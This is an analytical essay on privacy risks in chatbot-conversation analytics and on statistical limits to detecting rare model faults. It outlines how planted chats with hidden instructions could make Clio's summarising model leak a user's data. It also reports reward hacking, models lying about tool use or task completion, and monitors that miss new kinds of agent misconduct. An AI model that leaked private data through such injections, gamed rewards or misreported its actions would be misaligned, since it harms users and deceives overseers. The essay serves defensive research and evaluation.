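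Random sampling makes the attack harder than these figures show, because the experiments always included the target's chat in the data. Suppose a real study samples one conversation in a thousand. The attacker would need to create about 50,000 chats to get about 50 into the sample. The target's conversation would also have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being selected, which the attacker cannot improve. If the attack then succeeded 2% of the time, the overall chance of success would be about one in 50,000.

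An attacker who doesn't know the minimum cluster size can plant extra chats to make sure of reaching it, but the model that describes the cluster reads only some of the summaries, so extra chats make it less likely to read the target's. In a test with 100,000 conversations and 1,000 planted chats, using a copy of Clio that ran on Claude models, the planted chats landed in the same cluster as the target's chat 9% of the time. When they did, the target's summary had about a 5% chance of being among the 50 that the model read. The overall chance was therefore roughly one in 200, before any allowance for sampling. A real attacker would also need many accounts, because the real Clio's threshold counts accounts as well as chats, while the one in the copy's pseudocode counts only chats.

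Some of Anthropic's studies protect users less well because they group fewer conversations together. The disempowerment study began with 1.5 million conversations, but its analysis of false beliefs clustered only 7,200 of them. Planted chats that passed the initial sampling and filtering would be mixed with far fewer other conversations there. Users would be even more exposed if a small business analysed every conversation with its own chatbot, since it would have few conversations and no random sampling to protect them.

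These calculations make a successful attack on one chosen Claude user look very unlikely. They are less reassuring about Clio's design, because most of the protection comes from traffic volume and sampling, and little from the models that are supposed to remove private information.

### Anthropic's reply and the 2026 audit

Annamalai and colleagues reported the weakness to Anthropic. They say the company promptly gave feedback on how feasible such an attack would be and acknowledged the general risk. It was exploring restrictions on access to the system and better ways to detect and filter sensitive content in the summaries and cluster descriptions. Annamalai and colleagues doubt that these measures will be enough without a formal guarantee, because no filter catches everything and an attacker can disguise the leak. In one version of their attack, the description looked like a request for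 help with an academic paper about the disease.

Anthropic later commissioned an outside test before publishing clusters from its pilot with external researchers. According to its August 2026 appendix, Anthropic gave the clusters and its threat model to privacy specialists at Imperial College London. They had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits, with more available, to try to identify users or otherwise violate the threat model.

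Anthropic based the imagined adversary on the UK data protection regulator's "motivated intruder", a competent person who will use any public source to identify someone, and added access to the most capable AI models. The adversary succeeds by linking a named person to their use of Claude, learning something sensitive about a person or a small group, or connecting an organisation to a non-public activity. Narrowing a cluster to a handful of real people can also count as success if the subject is sensitive enough.

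The specialists identified nobody and found no violation. They linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the description had kept distinctive wording from the project. Anthropic does not count this as a violation, since many unrelated people use the project and the link exposed none of them. It still plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially and to make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive phrases. It will also run the specialists' linking method on future releases.

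This is better evidence than the 2024 audit because the testers were outsiders trying to identify people. But they worked from finished clusters, so they couldn't plant conversations. Their result suggests that a curious reader of the published data probably can't identify anyone, but it provides no evidence about an attack like CLIOPATRA.

Anthropic relies on argument to address deliberate attacks on users' privacy. It publishes a study's sampling dates only afterwards, so an outsider would have to plant conversations without knowing the dates or the research question. Those conversations would then have to be randomly sampled, cluster tightly and get past both automated checks and the staff who read every description before release. Anthropic considers this possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward. As for malicious researchers, it says that researchers never run the system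 themselves and that its staff review their study designs.

Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit and the threat model leave out the most dangerous attacker, a researcher (or a researcher's acquaintance) who plants conversations and could know the question in advance. They also dispute that the number of conversations needed is prohibitive, citing Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse as evidence that malicious actors routinely create conversations on that scale. In their view, an audit is most informative when it assumes an adversary stronger than the most practical one.

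The pilot's timing lends some weight to this objection. Anthropic began working with its partners in February 2026 and sampled conversations from April and May, so a dishonest partner might have known roughly what to plant before the sampling began. Nothing suggests that any partner did this. Anthropic could largely prevent it by sampling only conversations that took place before a researcher proposed the study.

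Higher minimums should also help, even if an attacker plants more chats to meet them. If the describing model still reads 50 summaries, the target's summary has only a 10% chance of being selected in a cluster of 500. Anthropic could measure the remaining risk by having consenting employees put invented secrets in their own conversations and hiring a team to try to extract them from a real run.

Annamalai and colleagues argue that systems at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google are also vulnerable to poisoning, although they tested none of the three. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT use seems safer in one respect, because its models choose labels from fixed lists and so cannot write out someone's API key.

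Counts can leak information too. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. Even if the system hides the "high" category because it is too small, a reader can work out that it contains one conversation. Anthropic doesn't treat this as a harm unless it exposes someone. A more reliable solution is to avoid publishing exact counts.

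### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that the published result would be almost equally likely with or without any one person's data. In the version that applies here, the unit is one conversation. Let x be a set of conversations and x′ the same set with one conversation added or removed. Let M be the procedure that turns conversations into published results, with some randomness built in. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair x and x′ and every set E of possible results,

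Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Here ε (epsilon) limits how much one conversation can change the probability of any result, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The second parameter, δ (delta), allows an exception to that limit and is usually tiny, such as one in 100,000.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that the teacher's conversation about multiple sclerosis is in the data. With δ = 0, seeing the results can multiply the odds by at most e^ε. If ε is 1, the attacker's estimate can rise to at most 2.7%. If ε is 5, it could reach 60%, and if ε is 10, more than 99%. These are upper limits, and a real attacker may learn much less.

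The usual method is to add random noise to counts. Suppose 12 conversations in a cluster mention multiple sclerosis, including the teacher's. The procedure adds a random whole number z, drawn with probability proportional to e^(−ε|z|). A published count of 15 requires noise of 3 if her conversation is in the data and 4 if it isn't. Noise of 3 is e^ε times as likely as noise of 4, which is the largest ratio the definition allows.

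The inequality must hold for every possible set of conversations, including one that an attacker has filled with planted chats, and regardless of what the attacker knows. Clio's thresholds fail when all but one of the conversations in a cluster are fake, but the differential privacy guarantee for the real one remains the same.

### URANIA

*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Google that produces cluster descriptions with this guarantee. Much like Clio, it first summarises each conversation and converts the summary into an embedding. It then uses a private form of k-means, which adds noise to the cluster centres and never releases which conversations belong to each cluster.

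URANIA next adds noise to each cluster's size and skips clusters that appear too small. For the rest, a model reads a sample of the conversations and chooses up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list. URANIA counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the keywords with the highest noisy counts. A model then writes each cluster's description from those keywords, without seeing any conversation or summary.

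This last restriction makes a privacy guarantee possible for text that a language model writes. Further processing of a differentially private result is also private, so the model can use the keywords in any way without weakening the guarantee. A hidden instruction in a planted chat can affect only the five keywords that the chat contributes. The total ε is the sum of the ε values for the clustering, the cluster sizes and the keyword counts, and building the keyword list privately adds to it.

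The amount of noise depends on how the system divides ε. One conversation can change five keyword counts, so each count gets a fifth of the ε reserved for keywords. If the system reserves 5 for keywords, the typical error in a count is about 1.4. If it reserves 1, the error is about 7. An error of 7 hardly matters for a keyword that appears in 100 conversations, but it can hide one that appears in four. Noise can also make an empty cluster look large enough to publish. URANIA then gives the cluster random keywords, and an analyst may investigate a group of conversations that doesn't exist.

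Liu and colleagues compared URANIA with a simplified version of Clio on conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M. They measured how many of the topics in the Clio-like system's output also appeared in URANIA's, and used a model to judge which system's description fit a given conversation better. The ε totals below include 1 for cluster sizes and 1 for the keyword list.

| Liu and colleagues' setting | Total ε | Topics covered | URANIA's description preferred |
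|---|---|---|---|
| Very low privacy | 17 | 72% | 62% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 46% | 65% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 27% | 69% |
| High privacy | 5 | 8% | 64% |

Even without noise, URANIA covered only 91% of the topics. With strong noise, most of them disappeared, largely because the private clustering produced fewer useful centres. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. The label "high privacy" overstates the protection at an ε of 5, which could in theory let an observer's suspicion rise from 1% to 60%.

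The preference for URANIA's descriptions does not show that they were good. When a model scored the descriptions separately from 1 to 5, both systems averaged below 1.4, so the judge was choosing between two poor descriptions. The comparison also measures only how well a description fits a conversation. It does not account for the topics URANIA left out, which matter more to a developer looking for unexpected faults.

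The keyword list also limits URANIA's usefulness for that purpose. The lists that Liu and colleagues built privately contained about 200 words. If none of them refers to flattery, the keywords can't show that a model is flattering its users. The list can be drawn from the conversations themselves, but only words common enough to be picked out despite the noise will appear on it.

Annamalai and colleagues tested URANIA against their attack under conditions that favoured the attacker, with the possible diseases as the keyword list. With an ε of 25, the attacker's answers were right 15 to 51% of the time, depending on the models, compared with 100% against Clio. Noise often put an unrelated disease in the description, so the attacker could no longer rely on it. With an ε of 50, the answers were right 58 to 100% of the time.

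These values are far too large to give a meaningful guarantee, as the attackers point out. With an ε of 25, one conversation could in theory make a result 70 billion times more likely. URANIA still blocked much of the attack, so the noise and the restricted vocabulary help in practice even when the formal guarantee is very weak. The comparison is not fully independent, because Peter Kairouz of Google Research co-authored both the attack and URANIA.

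### Later systems

Kairouz also co-authored *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), which describes a newer system that Google researchers designed to answer questions analysts choose in advance. A model first works out which attributes the questions require, such as the topic of a conversation and the kind of answer the assistant gave. The system then finds categories for each attribute in the conversations and keeps those common enough to be detected despite the noise. Next, a model suggests likely categories that this process missed. Finally, the system publishes an artificial table that approximately preserves the patterns in the real data, including links between attributes, but whose rows match no real conversations.

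These links could help evaluate a model. If one attribute is the topic and another is whether the assistant flattered the user, the table would give estimates of each topic's share of traffic, p(c), and the rate of flattery within that topic, m(c), without exposing exact counts.

On WildChat with an ε of 1, SHIP's table led to correct answers to 63% of factual questions about the data, compared with 45% for the best alternative and 6% for URANIA. SHIP's accuracy fell to 53% at an ε of 5 and was 59% at 10, which suggests that noise was not its main limitation. URANIA did badly partly because its designers meant it for open-ended exploration, not precise questions.

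Chen and colleagues note that the test may favour their system, SHIP, because both SHIP and the reference answers organise categories in three levels. They did not measure how much this helped. SHIP also failed to recover the longer sequences of topics in conversations that changed subject, so it might have trouble capturing a fault that develops over fifty turns. Because SHIP builds its table around specified questions, Chen and colleagues leave the discovery of unanticipated patterns to future work.

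Google has used URANIA on real traffic. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.1 million conversations from early 2026 in which people used Google's Gemini chatbot to create or edit images. Nobody looked at an individual image or prompt. The study reports about 800 clusters, from restaurant menus to pictures of people in Brazil football shirts, and leaves out clusters of fewer than 50 conversations. It also gives noisy answers to fixed questions, such as whether a user asked to change the lighting.

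The study states a total ε of at most 0.04, with δ = 0. That is a very strong guarantee, under which a suspicion of 1% could rise only to 1.04%. Random sampling probably helps a great deal. If each conversation enters the sample with probability q, an analysis with a given ε has an effective value of

ε′ = ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1))

for conversations in the full traffic. With a 1% sample, an ε of 1.6 becomes about 0.04. This works only if nobody knows which conversations are in the sample. The study's privacy accounting does not give its sampling rate, so readers can't check the figure this way.

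It is encouraging that so many clusters remained under a much stricter limit than any in URANIA's original tests. But Tucker-Ray and colleagues did not compare their clusters with clusters made without noise, so it isn't clear how many topics they lost. The noise also prevented precise comparisons of the language people used in different kinds of request. The researchers described what users wanted from Gemini but did not look for faults in its responses.

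The guarantee also applies to each conversation separately, so in the worst case the limits for one person's conversations add up. Someone with 100 conversations about images would have a combined ε of 4 instead of 0.04, enough in theory to raise a 1% suspicion to about 36%. People who confide in a chatbot every night would therefore have the weakest protection, though they often have the most to keep private. Liu and colleagues consider a guarantee covering all of a person's conversations an open research problem.

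## How rare a behaviour can be and still be found

Thresholds and noise protect users by hiding small groups of conversations, so they can also hide a rare model fault that appears in only a few. Even without these protections, analysts need a sample large enough to contain the fault and a reliable way to recognise it.

### The chance of seeing a case

Let p be the prevalence of a behaviour. The chance of seeing it at least once in n random conversations is

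1 − (1 − p)^n

If a behaviour occurs in a small fraction p of conversations, a random sample of about 3/p conversations has a 95% chance of containing at least one case. For example, if a model gives dangerous advice about mixing medicines in one conversation in 100,000, the sample would need to be about 300,000 conversations. An analyst who checks that many without error and finds no cases can be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100,000, but no sample can show that it is zero.

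The formula assumes the conversations are independent. If one person asks the same question fifty times, the sample contains less information than an independent sample of the same size, so taking one conversation per user is safer.

A single odd reply among 300,000 looks like an accident. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI set a stricter standard when they searched ChatGPT traffic for unlisted kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that their automated audit would catch any kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 sampled items. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and accepted a 5% risk that at least one would appear fewer than ten times. This limits the risk for each kind to 0.5%, which requires about 20 expected cases, so the detection limit is 20 in 700,000, or roughly 0.003%. If one sighting of one kind had been enough, the limit would have been 3 in 700,000, almost seven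 times lower.

The audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4's traffic. This rules out new misbehaviour at rates above 0.003% only if the audit catches everything that appears ten times. Williams and colleagues admit that their evidence for this is limited, since it comes from one fairly common earlier fault. A fault just below that rate would still occur almost 300 times a day on a service that sends ten million replies daily. A sample of a million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of containing a catastrophe that happens once in ten million.

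### What the privacy thresholds hide

If a model gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation in 100,000, a million conversations would contain about ten cases. Suppose the system discards clusters of fewer than 50 conversations (Anthropic doesn't publish its real minimum). If the ten cases form their own cluster, the system deletes it. If k-means groups them with 140 ordinary questions about medicines, the system keeps the cluster, but its name will describe the ordinary questions, which make up 93% of it. In either case, the analyst sees no sign of the dangerous advice.

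To have a 95% chance of collecting at least 50 cases, an analyst needs about 62/p conversations. Here that is 6.2 million, about twenty times as many as it takes to see one case. The cases must also come from enough different accounts and land in the same cluster. The analyst would have to increase the number of clusters along with the sample, or the clusters would grow and absorb the rare cases. Processing 6.2 million conversations would cost only about $3,000 at the 2024 prices that Tamkin and colleagues give, but a small service may not have that many.

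Anthropic's outside research partners used a sample of 250,000 conversations. A sample of that size has a 95% chance of including a behaviour that occurs once in 83,000 conversations, but the behaviour must occur about once in 4,000 to fill a cluster of 50 conversations. In the disempowerment study, the severe rate for false beliefs (about 1 in 1,300) would be high enough to fill such a cluster, but the severe rate for actions (about 1 in 6,000) would be too low.

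Differential privacy also hides small clusters. Liu and colleagues' system, URANIA, skips any cluster whose size, after noise is added, falls below a threshold. If the threshold is 50 and the noise is set with ε = 1, the typical error in a cluster's size is about 1.4, so a cluster of ten conversations has almost no chance of appearing.

Better engineering can't remove this limit, because it follows from the definition of differential privacy. Suppose a system finds its categories in the data, and only one conversation contains a certain fault. Without that conversation the category could not appear, so its probability would be zero. With the conversation included, the probability can be at most e^ε × 0 + δ, which is just δ. Applying the definition again for each further case shows that the chance of publishing a category with m cases is at most

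δ × (e^(mε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

With ε at 1 and δ at one in 100,000, any system with this guarantee has at most about a 13% chance of detecting a new kind of failure with ten cases. Raising ε to 5 would almost remove this limit by the fourth case, but would protect users much less.

The limit applies only to categories that the system discovers. If the analyst names a category in advance, the system can publish a noisy count of it, however small. With an ε of 1, a count of ten would typically be off by 1.4, which is accurate enough to be useful. Differential privacy therefore hides unexpected failures much more than expected ones, a drawback for a method meant to find failures that the tests missed.

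### When the grader makes mistakes

Analysts need a grader to count a named behaviour, and graders miss some true cases and flag some clean conversations. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of clean conversations that it does not flag.

Suppose a fault occurs in 0.1% of conversations, and the grader has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Out of 100,000 conversations, 100 contain the fault and the grader flags 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 99,900, which is 999. In total it flags 1,089 conversations, and only about 8% of them contain the fault. Reporting the share flagged, 1.1%, as the fault rate would overstate it about elevenfold.

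If f is the share of conversations flagged, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, the analyst can recover the true rate with

p = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Epidemiologists use this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to correct the results of screening tests. In the example it gives 0.00089 / 0.89, which is 0.1%.

Small errors in the assumed specificity can greatly change the corrected rate. If the grader's specificity were 98.9% but the analyst assumed 99%, the formula would return 0.21%, twice the true rate. If the specificity were 99.1%, the estimate would be slightly below zero. Measuring specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point takes about 38,000 conversations known to be clean.

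Checking a sample of the flags usually takes less work. If people read 500 flags chosen at random and found 41 real cases, the share of all flags that are real would probably be between 6% and 11%. Multiplying that share by the flag rate would give an estimate that the grader catches faults in 0.06% to 0.12% of conversations. This estimate leaves out the faults the grader misses, but it doesn't require knowing the grader's specificity.

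The drawback is that somebody has to read 500 private conversations, and Anthropic built Clio to avoid that kind of reading. Another model could check the flags instead. If it were as accurate as the original grader and made independent mistakes, it would keep 81 of the 90 true cases and only about 10 of the 999 false alarms. However, two models from the same family may misread the same conversations, in which case the second check would remove few of the false alarms.

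For some behaviours, graders raise far fewer false alarms than in this example. When Williams and colleagues graded real traffic from GPT-5, they measured extremist content in 0.1 of every 100,000 replies. Even if every flag had been wrong, the false-alarm rate would have been only about one in a million. But a low rate doesn't show that the grader catches most true cases, because a grader that missed nearly everything would also produce few flags. Williams and colleagues say their measurements "may be imperfect". A sycophancy grader will probably raise more false alarms, because extremist content is fairly distinctive while flattery is hard to tell apart from kindness.

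Comparing many clusters creates further false alarms. Suppose an analyst applies the 99%-specific grader to 5,000 clusters of 100 conversations, and the fault is equally common in all of them. The average cluster will have about one flag, but about 25 will have five or more by chance. If the analyst instead tests each cluster for an unusual rate at the 5% significance level, about 250 will seem unusual. A grader's mistakes also tend to concentrate in certain topics, as happened when Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged people's résumés, so the clusters with the most flags may be the ones it most often misclassifies.

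One remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of clusters, so that each is tested at the one-in-100,000 level, but this also misses many real differences. It would be better to treat the 25 clusters as leads, define a fixed category for each and grade a fresh sample. Probably none of the clusters that reached five flags by chance would do so again, although a topic that the grader systematically misclassifies would still get many flags.

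### Looking where a fault is likely

For very rare failures, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations where misbehaviour is likely, then correcting for the skew. They leave this to future work, but cite several papers on estimating rare outputs, including *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025).

An invented example shows what an analyst could gain. Ten million conversations contain 100 cases of a fault, and a cheap classifier marks 1% of the conversations as risky. That 1% contains 80 of the cases. Grading all 100,000 risky conversations would find the 80, assuming a perfect grader, while grading 100,000 random ones would find about one. To estimate the overall prevalence, the analyst weights the rate in each group by the group's share of traffic:

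P = W₁r₁ + W₂r₂

Here W₁ and W₂ are the shares of risky and other conversations, and r₁ and r₂ are the rates of the fault in each. The risky group contributes 0.01 × 0.08%, or 0.0008%, to the overall rate. If the analyst also grades 100,000 of the other conversations and finds no instance of the fault, the rate there could still be as high as 0.003%, almost four times the risky group's contribution. Targeted sampling can therefore establish a minimum rate for a fault, but it gives much weaker evidence of the maximum.

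### Five conversations about an election

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), published on 14 October, reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations using Insights. They were a random sample of US conversations from 21 to 27 September, according to Financial Express' *Claude will answer ‘Where do I vote?’ and deliver election results* (2026). About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. People asked Claude whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of the conversations, and made requests that violated Anthropic's election rules in about 0.002%.

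If that last figure, 0.002%, is a share of the whole sample, it represents about five conversations, or four to six allowing for rounding. It can't be a share of the roughly 1,275 election conversations or the roughly 14,375 political ones, because 0.002% of either would be less than one conversation.

In its analysis of the 2024 election, Anthropic described violations as a proportion of election-related conversations. By that measure, five violations in September 2026 would be about 0.4%, roughly 200 times the published figure. Comparing the two elections would require calculating both rates the same way.

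With only five cases, chance alone gives the rate a 95% range of about 0.0006% to 0.005%. If another week's sample had contained ten violations, the difference could easily have been due to chance. The result supports Anthropic's claim that violations were rare, but it is too imprecise to reveal a trend. The count also includes only the violations that the system recognised. If the system missed half, the sample contained ten.

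Five conversations would not fill a cluster of 50 either. A count of a predefined category can include cases that the clusters would hide.

Analysts can also collect more cases by sampling at times when the relevant conversations are common. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10% of US conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting. If 0.4% of election conversations had still broken the rules, a sample of 250,000 from that day would have contained about 50 violations. Anthropic says misuse remained rare. It also found that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures than in better-known contests. The September sample contained only about 25 requests for a voting recommendation, too few to compare different kinds of contest reliably.

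### Broad shifts need far less data

A change in a common behaviour is much easier to detect. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a fault has become more common from one model to the next. The usual standard is a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real change of the given size. If the rates are p₁ and p₂, the analyst needs about

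n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

graded conversations from each model. For a rise from 2% to 3%, that is about 3,800.

Grader error matters less when comparing two models. With 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, the measured rates would be about 2.8% and 3.7%, and the analyst would need about 6,200 conversations per model. False alarms raise both rates by nearly the same amount, so they mostly cancel out, unless the new model's style causes more of them.

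A very large change can show up in a few hundred answers. *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (CITP Blog, 2026) describes how Princeton researchers sent set questions through volunteers' own ChatGPT accounts before and after the midterms. When people stated a priority and asked about voting, ChatGPT named a better-matching candidate in 2 of 576 answers before the election and 34 of 616 afterwards. By the formula above, about 160 independent answers per round would be enough to detect a change of that size. But the researchers had put some questions into the past tense, asking whom the person should have voted for, and ChatGPT may treat that as a safer question, so the counts don't establish why the answers changed.

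The rise in sycophancy in April 2025 was probably a broad shift too. OpenAI has not published the rate, but if the update had raised sycophancy from 2% to 3% of replies, grading 3,800 replies from each version would probably have revealed it. For a rise from 5% to 10%, about 430 from each would have been enough. Even a small A/B test on a service with 500 million weekly users could have supplied that many, but OpenAI had no measure of sycophancy to grade them with.

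Halving the difference between two models' rates roughly quadruples the sample needed to detect it. Detecting a rise from 2% to 2.1% takes about 315,000 graded conversations per model.

A change is easier to detect if the analyst knows which conversations it affects. In Anthropic's guidance study, requests for relationship advice made up about 0.72% of conversations. Suppose sycophancy rose from 25% to 35% only in those conversations, on a service where the overall rate had been 2%. The overall rate would rise by only 0.07 percentage points, and detecting that would take about 600,000 graded conversations per model. An analyst who looked only at relationship advice would need about 330 per model, which a classifier could find among about 45,000 unfiltered conversations.

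## Replaying past conversations with an unreleased model

A large service quickly accumulates 45,000 conversations with a new model, but by then many people have already acted on the model's advice. Deployment simulation lets a developer count the faults in a large number of a new model's replies before deciding whether to release the model. The developer takes conversations that people had with the old model, cuts each one off after one of the user's messages, and has the unreleased model write the next reply, which no user ever sees.

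The fullest account of OpenAI's method is the paper that Williams and colleagues published in July 2026. Three of them had described an earlier version, called "production evaluations", in December 2025 as a way to avoid evaluation awareness and anticipate misbehaviour. OpenAI first tried the method on a release with GPT-5.4 Thinking, as reported in the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026). It used replay mainly to check for very large increases in misbehaviour, because the earlier research had shown that replay could predict those.

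### From an old opening to a forecast

The developer first draws a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the deployed model, Y. For each one, the developer keeps the conversation up to and including that message and deletes the rest. The remaining conversation may be a single question or forty exchanges. The new model, X, then writes the next reply under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.

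Third, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not on the list of known kinds, and the developer adds any important ones. Fourth, the developer settles on a grader for every kind on the list and runs the graders on the replies. Fifth, if the developer releases the model, it runs the same graders on real traffic and compares the results.

Williams and colleagues write X → Y for the set of replies that model X gives to openings from model Y's conversations. For a kind of misbehaviour c, r_c(X → Y) is the share of those replies that contain it, and r_c(X) is the share once X is in real use. (In the first section, c stood for a context.) The forecast is simply

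r_c(X) ≈ r_c(X → Y)

GPT-5.4 produced hateful content in 25.1 of every 100,000 replies when it continued conversations that people had begun with GPT-5.2. After release, its actual rate was 39.0, compared with 17.9 for GPT-5.2. The replayed conversations correctly predicted an increase, but only about a third of its actual size.

Replay forecasts how often a new model will misbehave after release by measuring its misbehaviour rates on the mix of contexts in the old model's traffic. Evaluators therefore don't have to guess which contexts matter, whereas the designers of an ordinary test set do. The forecast can still be wrong if the mix changes after release, if the replay conditions differ from the real ones, or if the graders make mistakes.

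### How OpenAI tested the forecasts

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, involving four successive reasoning models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned forbidden content or sensitive conversations, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the others were ways of misleading the user, such as inventing the result of a search or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

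The researchers compared replay with two simpler methods. One was to use OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a test set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI uses this set in system cards and launch decisions. The other was to assume that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, so GPT-5.4 provided the fairest test. The researchers registered a first set of forecasts in early March, before the model's release. They then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before they first looked at the real results. The second set was therefore blind, but people had already been using the model for weeks.

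### Direction and size

Replay did best at predicting whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. Among the kinds of forbidden content that both methods covered, there were 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%). Across all kinds of misbehaviour, including those that Challenging Prompts doesn't cover, replay was right 84% of the time.

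The comparison covers only thirteen changes, and the two methods disagreed on five of them. Replay was right about all five, which would happen by luck about one time in 32 if neither method were better. Three of the five concerned extremist content. No model had ever failed the extremism prompts, so Challenging Prompts predicted no change, while the real rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000, fell to 0.8 and rose again to 4.6. This is a fair criticism of that test set, but a narrower finding than the gap between 92% and 54% suggests.

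OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary published in June, gives a median error factor of 1.5 for the forecast rates. If the real rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast was 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Even a forecaster who ignored the new model would get a high correlation, because fabricated facts are common and extremist content is rare whichever model people use.

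The comparison with "nothing changes" is therefore more demanding. Williams and colleagues had chosen the scoring rule in advance. If K of N real replies contained the fault and the forecast rate was p, the score was

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

The score is lowest, and so best, when p equals the real share, K/N. Replay scored better than the assumption of no change for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, but its average score was slightly worse. The test gave a p-value of 0.66, which is no evidence that replay was better.

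This average depends heavily on the most common faults. For fabricated facts, replay predicted a rate of 127 per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 322, and the previous model's rate of 268 was a closer estimate. Without that category, replay would have been more accurate on average than using the previous model's rates. Replay did much better on lying about tools, another common fault. It predicted 198 per 100,000, and the real rate rose from 65 with GPT-5.2 to 207 with GPT-5.4. If this category were excluded instead, replay would have lost by much more.

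Replay had a smaller error than a forecast of no change for eight of the 11 rates that changed by at least 1.5 times, but for only three of the nine that changed less. This split is partly unavoidable, because a forecast of no change is accurate when a rate changes little. Developers can't use the split to choose a method, because they don't know in advance which rates will change. But a forecast of no change can never warn them of an increase, and a developer about to release a model would gladly accept some noise to learn that the model was going to lie about its tools three times as often.

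Replay scored better than Challenging Prompts for six of nine kinds of forbidden content (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmatory, because they had found and corrected a mistake in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the results. They also corrected a mistyped rate for fabricated facts, an error that had favoured their own method. The original March forecasts, the only ones made entirely before release, did not clearly beat either an assumption of no change (p = 0.64) or Challenging Prompts (p = 0.13).

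### Calculator hacking

When GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, it had a fault that no earlier model in the series had shown. It used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. Asked to add up a list of prices, for instance, it might type the sum into the browser tool and present the step as research. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and classes it as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn its training reward without doing what the reward was supposed to encourage. (Here, presumably, the training had encouraged searching.)

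Nobody would reasonably have thought to write a test for this behaviour in advance. But when Williams and colleagues later had GPT-5.1 continue conversations from GPT-5's traffic, their automated audit found it. The audit would have found it before release if OpenAI had run it then. The old conversations contained the kind of request that triggered the fault in GPT-5.1, but not the fault itself. This is the best evidence that replay can find something nobody was looking for. The fault was the only significant new one in ChatGPT that the researchers knew of in the period they studied.

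This is only one case, though, and an easy one, because calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study. The researchers also already knew about the behaviour when they ran the audit, which must have made it easier to recognise.

Better evidence on unlisted faults comes from OpenAI's coding agents, which write and run programs for its staff. A monitor grades the severity of each agent's conduct from 0 to 4. For the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI removed one known category of misbehaviour at a time from the monitor's instructions and checked whether the monitor still detected it. The monitor graded 95% of the serious cases 2 or higher, but fewer than half 3 or higher. Human reviewers mainly looked at cases graded 3 or 4, so they would have missed more than half of the serious cases of a new kind. OpenAI was working on further checks to send unusual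 low-graded cases to human reviewers.

Calculator hacking also produced the worst forecast in the study. The real rate had fallen to 11.0 per 100,000 replies by GPT-5.2. Replay predicted that it would fall further to 1.7 with GPT-5.4, but it roughly tripled to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues say that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

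### Errors from the replay and errors from changed conversations

A forecast can miss because the replay conditions were unrealistic or because people began to have different conversations. To separate the two, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The real rates for those conversations are known, so any difference must come from the replay itself (or from chance). The ratio of forecast to real rate then splits into two factors:

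r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first factor on the right is the effect of using GPT-5.2's conversations instead of GPT-5.4's. The second is the effect of the replay conditions. If one factor is 2 and the other is ½, the forecast will be perfect by luck. Williams and colleagues found that the two errors sometimes partly canceled.

The large errors came mostly from the replay conditions. With a perfect replay, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the replay conditions account for a factor of at least eight (21 divided by 2.5). This makes sense for a fault that depends on how a browser tool responds. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software behind ChatGPT, and they have since corrected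 it.

This is encouraging, because a company can fix its software more easily than it can foresee what people will ask. But the four models were closely related and released a few months apart. A model that attracted new kinds of users could produce a much larger error in the first factor.

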